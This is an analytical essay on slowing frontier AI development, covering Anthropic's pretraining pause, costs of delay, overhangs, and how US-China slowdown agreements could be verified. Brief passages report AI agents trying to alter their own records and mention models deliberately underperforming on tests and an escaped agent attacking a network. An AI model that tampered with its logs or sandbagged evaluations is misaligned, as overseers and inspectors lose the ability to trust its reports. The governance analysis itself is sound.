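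The AI Futures Project estimates that delaying a company's pretraining by six weeks, while the rest of its research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from the project's computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. Lifland says the estimate is probably slightly too low.

Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks sets AI research back by much less than six weeks, because pretraining is only one part of the research. During the delay, researchers can improve existing models and find better algorithms, which they can then use in the delayed run. They lose six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made their research 6% faster, 42 days without it would set them back about two and a half days. If all research had stopped as well, the setback would have been close to the full six weeks.

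The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new AI model and directly keep it out of capabilities research. The table gives the median delays from the same computer model, with Lifland's estimates in the first two columns of results and Gould and Bostock's in the last.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
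|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

A 60-day wait adds less than 60 days per generation of models, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland's figures for the 60-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Even under those assumptions, the wait gains about a third of a year, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

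Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because the delay uses up a large part of Anthropic's possible lead over its American competitors but gives the world very little extra time, or none if another company reaches the same capabilities first.

The figure of 2 to 3 days also doesn't include the benefits of the work Anthropic wanted the time for. If better security prevented the theft of a model, it could keep a rival from jumping ahead by months. One reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, but it wouldn't explain why the company moved so many staff. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician,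 had earlier told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The delay and the staff moves are weak evidence against that.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when one ought to stop. The comparison is fair about the size of the effect, but Anthropic describes the wait as a small first step, and Lifland thinks it is useful practice for longer waits.

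### Using a lead to buy safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew a different conclusion from the danger of misaligned AI. In 2024 he argued that America should compete fiercely to stay ahead, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". America could then "cash in" part of the lead by doing extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion, and use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. A state with a rival close behind would have too small a lead to do either. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this part of his case, since a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions without being overtaken.

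Slowing down for a few months once dangerous systems exist might also be worth more than slowing down for a year now. Researchers can learn more about such systems when they have some to study, and by then AI itself could do much of the safety work.

But racing to lengthen a lead also leaves less time before superintelligence arrives. Suppose a sprint adds six months to America's lead but brings superintelligence forward by 12 months. America could spend the six extra months on safety, but it would have lost 12 earlier months, so the sprint would help only if the later months were more than twice as useful. Slowing the country that is behind, for example with chip controls, would lengthen the lead without bringing superintelligence forward.

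Rendall and colleagues raise several other objections. China might attack before America finished. If it didn't, America would still have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules, or disarm it without unacceptable harm. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in America. And the plan assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety, but the Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting to.

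The last objection seems the most serious, because Aschenbrenner wants America to use its lead to slow down just when that would be hardest. By the earlier figures, a leader that pauses for 4.5 months loses five times as many doublings at the end of the acceleration as at the start. Anthropic has shown that a leading company will give up six weeks while that still means losing fairly little progress, which is weak evidence that a government would give up several months later in the acceleration.

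Companies can make a similar argument for staying in the race. RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping would be a mistake if the competitor simply went ahead, but it might also persuade others to stop. If a general slowdown would raise the chance of success to 90%, stopping is the better choice when it has more than a two-in-three chance of causing one. If the company put its own chance of success at 70% instead of 80%, that threshold would fall to one in three. A company that overrates its own carefulness will therefore be much too reluctant to stop.

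Amodei's published position is more moderate. He says his company's strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese official could make the same argument about America.

### Whether speed could make states safer

A slowdown could extend the long, ambiguous period before AGI, which Sarah Kreps fears more than AGI's arrival. In her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, she compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between America and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

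A longer period of ambiguity could add a lot to the risk of war. If each year of ambiguity carries a 2% chance of war, the total chance is 6% over three years and 26% over 15. Anyone who wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 needs a reason to think the extra years would be safer than that.

Kreps also expects AGI to help once it arrives. It could model how a blockade or sanctions would affect each side, and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. If rivals used similar assumptions and tests, their forecasts might agree well enough to prevent some misunderstandings. She accepts that such systems could also repeat the same mistake at every step of a decision, or reinforce leaders' existing false beliefs.

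The weakness in the argument about ambiguity is that the yearly risk of war may rise with speed, because states have more reason to panic when a few months could decide the outcome. If a fast race raised that risk from 2% to 10%, three years would carry a 27% chance of war, slightly more than 15 slow years. Kreps also assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through signs such as published tests and the use of computing power. Those signs would make slow development safer too, so much of her case supports openness rather than speed.

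She was also writing with slower AI progress in mind. In September 2025 she put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, or no earlier than about 2040. The AI Futures Project would like to delay superintelligence until that same year, so development that she would have considered fast could count as a drastic slowdown today.

She writes mainly about war and much less about loss of control, a risk that speed increases. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage describes how competition had already reduced testing. Companies once held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. He accepts that better procedures explain some of this. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did, which is hard to explain except by competition.

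### What delay could cost

If AI would save lives, delaying it means that some people will die who could have been saved. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He may be too optimistic, but even a much smaller benefit would save millions of lives.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 10 million of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 10 million more deaths, or about 0.125% of the 8 billion people alive today. Counting only those people, the delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. If AI were to prevent all 60 million deaths, the reduction would have to exceed 0.75 points.

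Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should therefore accept a year's delay if it would remove even a tenth of that danger, but someone who puts it at 0.1% should reject the delay, because even removing the whole danger wouldn't justify it. People who also care about future generations will usually accept more delay, since extinction would prevent all of those generations from living. Later years of delay may be worth less than the first if the easiest safety work is done early.

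A delay would also reduce economic growth. A country can usually make up lost growth later, but that does little for people who are poor now. Slowing only automated research would reduce these losses, because companies could keep finding new uses for the models they already had, but it wouldn't eliminate them, since some cures may need more capable models.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would turn into something permanent. On this view, AI is improving so quickly mostly because investors keep putting in more money. A pause would frighten them, and restarting would be difficult. Progress would then depend mainly on chips slowly getting better. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

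Investors could lose confidence, which is a good reason to prefer a gradual slowdown to a sudden stop. But better chips and algorithms would eventually make advanced AI cheap enough to build without investment on today's scale, so a permanent halt seems unlikely. Rendall and colleagues see this as a problem for any moratorium, because in the long run someone could build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A slowdown therefore has to produce better safety methods or stronger institutions before that happens.

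### What builds up during a slowdown

A slowdown can also create what AI researchers call an overhang, stored-up progress that arrives all at once later. Larsen and colleagues describe several forms. If companies can't train better models, they may still discover better algorithms and save them. If they have to move chips away from capabilities research, they can move them back. If they have to wait before using a new model, the unused model is stored capability.

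This objection is strongest when the slowdown might end suddenly. Suppose AI develops at half its normal speed for two years, but companies keep the missing year of progress ready to use.

| How the slowdown ends | Speed afterwards | Time from the start until AI is back on its old path |
|---|---|---|
| Companies use all the stored progress within 3 months | 5 times normal | 2 years and 3 months |
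| Governments relax the limits over 2 years | 1.5 times normal | 4 years |
| The limits stay | Half normal | Never |

If AI capabilities jump suddenly when the limits end, the slowdown will have given people more time with weaker systems but much less time with stronger ones. The jump could also make rivals more likely to attack. A thief or a company that broke the rules could cause the same jump before the limits end.

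Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. Governments might lift the limits slowly, or never. This is a good answer if the agreement lasts, but a poor one if it could collapse in a crisis.

Choosing what to limit can also reduce the problem. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes delaying the use of new models while letting companies continue training, partly because delaying training lets unused algorithms build up. Larsen and colleagues would restrict research on better pretraining algorithms as well. That would leave fewer unused algorithms to release later, but it would also slow more of the useful work.

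### Riding out the transition

The "AGI Rideout" strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed for RAND, relies on resilience instead of racing or slowing down. It is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. America would protect its AI industry so that an attack or accident would do less damage to its progress. It would also prepare to counter its rivals' new military uses of AI, which could otherwise tempt them into aggression. The aim is to avoid a disaster and keep America's options open however AI develops.

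Rideout's main attraction is that America could begin it without anyone else's agreement. It could also make a race less dangerous. A state that can survive coming second has less to fear from losing, which corresponds to lower enmity in the models of corner-cutting. Rideout might therefore lead states to take more care, even though it doesn't require them to slow down.

Rideout deals much better with the risks of defeat and war than with the risk of losing control of AI. Strong defences might limit the damage from a rogue AI system, but they wouldn't give anyone more time to align it. Spare data centres that help an AI industry survive an attack could also make a rogue system harder to shut down. A government that adopted Rideout would still need a way to stop its own laboratories from automating research faster than they could make it safe.

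## Whether a slowdown could be agreed and verified

A slowdown that bound both America and China could gain much more time than either could gain by slowing down alone, but each government would want good evidence that the other was complying. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether America would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because he couldn't tell whether China would pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. We would expect this answer in a trust dilemma, where each side would prefer that both pause but doesn't want to risk pausing alone.

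### What an agreement would limit

The simplest rule is a limit on the computing power used in a single training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement of this kind, in which a coalition led by America and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using current AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses computing power as a stand-in for danger because researchers don't yet understand safety well enough to write a rule about safety itself.

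Better software would steadily weaken such a limit. If software keeps doubling the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, training a given model will take about a sixth of the computing power after one year and a fortieth after two. A model that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 2,500 after two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the research that improves the software.

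An agreement could instead restrict automated AI research directly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests capping how long AI agents may work unsupervised, monitoring how much computing power a company uses to run its own models, and forbidding AI systems from starting training runs. To verify compliance, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

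Governments could also limit how fast capabilities grow by testing each new model and holding it back if it had improved too much. Such a limit comes closest to what they care about. But it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test.

### How inspectors could check it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models were made as claimed, that those models follow the rules, that known data centres aren't doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so three strong checks achieve little if the fourth is weak.

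They propose six layers of verification, each of which could contribute to all four tasks:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | Needs development; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development; some versions could fit existing chips |
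| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Needs development; could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Usable soon; depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Usable soon; some people lie well |
| Intelligence gathering | States spy on each other | Already in use; hard to prove findings to others |

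Finding hidden data centres would start with chip records. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could compare their production and sales with the chips that each country declares, then use satellite images and electricity consumption to look for any that are missing. They could also count the chips in a data centre as soon as its owner let them in. Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server could help to confirm its location. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a reply arrives within five milliseconds of the server's signal, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server, though the timing doesn't show what the chip is doing.

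*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how a state could show that a training run followed the rules without revealing its code or data. Both sides first inspect the data centre and install monitoring to detect tampering. During training, a device in the network produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix what the data was without disclosing it. The state later sends the data itself to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Software there confirms that the data matches the commitments, checks it against the rules and releases only the result.

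Inspectors could check a training run by re-running a random sample of its steps rather than all of them. If a state had falsified 1% of the steps, re-running 300 would detect the falsification 95% of the time, but if it had falsified only 0.01%, the same check would detect it 3% of the time. Methods like this are therefore much better at finding large violations than small ones.

### How soon the tools could be ready

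Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states couldn't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features, which let two parties run a computation without seeing each other's data. Adding new features to chips would take several years, because companies would have to design the chips, manufacture them and replace enough of the old ones. Devices outside the chips might take only a few months to design, build and install.

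That last estimate seems optimistic for equipment that has to withstand a hostile government. In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* called for exercises in which experts try to evade the checks, and a year later Baker and colleagues still described many of the technologies as unbuilt or untested. They expected that the chip-based and device-based layers could be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress. If an intelligence explosion took 17 months, as in the earlier calculation, a government that started developing these tools only after it began would probably finish too late.

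On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues). They found that the available verification methods vary in maturity and need further testing. Their collaboration gives the two governments some shared technical work to start from, though it doesn't show that either would accept inspections.

### Why research is harder to check than training

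Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for months, which leaves plenty of evidence for inspectors. Research into better software can leave much less, because scientists can test some ideas in small experiments. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for larger projects, which use thousands of high-end chips over several months. Software research may produce a few pages of code that a state can store until the agreement ends.

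Running a finished model (inference) uses many chips, but inspectors would find it hard to tell what the model is being used for. The same data centre could answer customers' questions in the morning and run automated AI researchers in the afternoon. Inspectors can't always check the work by repeating it, because a model may answer the same question slightly differently each time. The records may also contain customers' private data.

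A small undeclared share of the chips could do a lot of research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run 20 million automated researchers. If sensors could account for the use of those chips only to within 1%, the company could hide 200,000 researchers, or 20,000 if the estimate is ten times too high. The hidden researchers would also need chips for experiments, and that use would be easier to notice.

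Automation also makes whistleblowers less useful. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 100 people know, there is an 87% chance that at least one reports it. If only 10 know, the chance is 18%. A government with fully automated research could run a secret project with very few people. This would weaken one of the few layers of verification that are nearly ready now, at the time it was most needed.

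### Inspectors inside the laboratories

The August AI Frontiers article on an international slowdown argues that states don't need new technology to verify one. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs and code, see how the company was using its chips, and question staff. They could also direct AI agents to search the records for violations. The article compares this to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases.

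Harack and colleagues doubt that human inspectors suit work this sensitive. They disagree with AI Frontiers mainly about how much secrecy states would insist on. They assume an agreement might have to cover militaries and intelligence agencies, which would never let a rival read their files. AI Frontiers argues that AI companies have little secrecy to lose, because employees change jobs often and foreign spies can already steal research.

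Companies with weak security are vulnerable to theft, but giving a rival's inspectors permanent access is very different. The leading country would lose more from inspections, since its laboratories have more to copy. It might still accept them if it feared an uncontrolled race more than losing its lead.

Inspectors would also need records they could trust. OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records in July, so a log of automated research could mislead the company as well as the inspectors. Whole-lab inspection would probably work best now, while people still supervise most of the research and can explain it.

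### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which an agreement between America and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Under the plan summarised in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5% of AI chips, using audited data centres called "whitesites". AI would improve quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of a human genius while researchers worked on alignment. Companies would later deploy millions of these systems. The verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and governments would have about ten years before someone could build a powerful AI on computers that nobody could track.

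Under the agreement, each country would install devices in the other's data centres to enforce the pauses, and would keep its own newest computers within the other's reach. A country that broke the agreement could therefore lose the computers it needed to benefit from breaking it. Publishing AI research would also make it harder for a company or government to hide a breakthrough.

If there were 10 million chips in the world, tracking 98.5% of them would leave 150,000 untracked, which is close to the scale of frontier AI development in early 2025. The untracked chips would be much less dangerous if they were scattered among many owners, and a state that gathered them in one place would risk discovery.

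A small secret project might also progress slowly. Suppose it had a tenth of a leading laboratory's chips, and the laboratory could double the quality of its software in 4.5 months. In the model behind the estimates of *r*, the first doubling would take the secret project about 14 months if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and more than nine years if $\lambda$ is 1.40. Even 14 months would give inspectors some time to find the project, provided it hadn't begun with a large breakthrough.

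*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises the plan's openness but objects that it contains no procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because two governments could see every chip and still disagree about whether a model was safe enough to release. A pause might last indefinitely if either government could veto its end, but the agreement would give each little protection if the other could end the pause alone.

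*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out the plan well for ten years. That figure is one person's guess, and good execution is the hardest part to count on. The piece also argues that a crude slowdown could backfire by using up political support and a country's lead while the world accumulated more chips. A reader of the project's announcement objected that politicians might never see AI as a race to superintelligence, and that a government that did might take over the companies.

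### Bringing China to a deal

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the objection that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They argue that America must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development unless China agrees to a joint slowdown. Tighter chip controls would be the most obvious way to throttle it.

An example shows when the threat could work. Suppose China values getting ahead at 1, staying second at 0.2 and a disaster at 0. Racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, which the agreement would remove. Without a disaster, a racing China has a 30% chance of getting ahead with its present chips and a 10% chance if America restricts its supply. Racing is then worth 0.35 to China with its present chips and 0.22 with fewer.

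| China's chance of getting ahead under the agreement | Value of the agreement | Would China accept without throttling? | Would China accept if throttled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | No | No |
| 10% | 0.28 | No | Yes |
| 20% | 0.36 | Yes | Yes |

With these numbers, even throttling can't make China accept permanent second place. It does widen the range of deals China would accept, but America could also get an agreement by offering better terms. These might include shared benefits from AI, or a promise to relax chip controls as China proved it was complying.

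Making the threat is risky. If China fell too far behind to win by waiting, it might gamble, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues, or turn to sabotage. The threat would also work only if China believed that America would stop throttling once China signed. For now, the threat isn't very credible, because the Trump administration has been approving sales of more powerful chips to China.

One anecdote suggests how the objection sounds in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls mentioning to a Chinese counterpart that America and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

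The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a global convention. Including countries beyond America and China could help with enforcement, because a secret project would probably need Dutch machines or Taiwanese chips. It would also give other countries a say over a danger they share. But each additional government would have its own demands, and a large negotiation could easily take longer than an intelligence explosion. America and China might therefore have to agree on temporary limits before a wider convention could settle permanent ones.

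### How much certainty a state would need

The most common objection to any of these agreements is that a rival might cheat, so much depends on how good the inspections are. Suppose a government is initially 50% confident that its rival will comply, and inspections would catch a cheat 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean report should then raise its confidence to 83%. In the earlier example where losing was as bad as a disaster, the government needed 80% confidence to hold back, so 83% would be just enough. If inspections caught only 60% of cheats, a clean report would raise its confidence to 71%, which would be too low.

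Inspections would also have to find a violation early enough for the other state to respond. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. Agreeing on the response beforehand seems wise, because otherwise the two governments would probably argue about what a violation meant while the research continued.

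### Intrusion and abuse

Verification gives governments information and power that they could misuse. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. For example, a device that can switch off chips in an emergency could also let a president shut down a political opponent's company, or let a rival state cripple an economy during a war.

Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce this danger. But Harack and colleagues point out that a shutdown might almost never happen if a few states could each veto it. No design completely avoids this trade-off. Letting inspectors report violations but not switch anything off lowers the risk of abuse, but governments would then need another way to stop a violator.

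Other critics fear surveillance of ordinary people. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to people who compared Plan A's chip tracking to an "Orwellian dystopia". It suggests that people in the technology industry often mistake ordinary regulation for something that only a world dictatorship could enforce. The reply is convincing while the rules cover only large data centres, because inspectors can count 100,000 specialised chips without searching anyone's laptop. It becomes weaker as better software reduces the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. If that number fell to 2,500, and later to 100, governments would have to monitor many more people or accept that the agreement no longer worked.

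### What the companies have proposed

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, asked the American government to support international work on the tools for a slowdown. It did not ask the government to impose one, which probably made the letter easier to sign. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter's message.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, democratic countries would coordinate limits among their companies, and America would then seek coordination with China. The second step would need government support because some agreements between competitors could be illegal. He considers the evaluators essential for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

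Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Their work could be useful practice for a future inspection system, but a Chinese official would have little reason to trust a report by American evaluators, especially if the company being evaluated had redacted the most important evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

Amodei also wants America to maintain its export controls, and he wrote that coordinated pacing could preserve America's lead. That may help his plan win support in Washington, but it would leave China in something close to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib think China would refuse.

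In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and broader pacing. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly response outside Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the company would benefit from the rules it was asking for. This might be true, but the rules could still reduce the danger.

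Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Amodei and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which could improve the prospects for legislation, though the president could still veto it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

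Official talks on AI grew out of a summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that China had announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but the United States had not yet issued a matching statement.

In September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent made the announcement after weekend talks with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, according to *US & China Just Agreed On Something* (Prompt Guy, 2026). The White House has since taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed.

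A hotline could prevent a war, though it wouldn't limit anyone's research. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese network, a prompt warning might persuade the Chinese government that the attack was an accident. This would work only if the US government knew about the incident in time and was willing to admit it.

Analysts disagree about how much more the dialogue should attempt. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for pacing to be on the agenda in September. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the talks as an arms control negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours sharing safety tests and experience of regulation, since China already requires companies to register and test their models. Sharing these would be much easier to agree on than a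 slowdown. It might also help both governments reach a similar view of the danger, which they would need before either accepted strict limits.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this.

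Both accounts support some form of human control, but neither mentions inspections or limits on training or automated research. The military commitment Bessent described would also be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious work, states would have only a limited ability to verify compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons.
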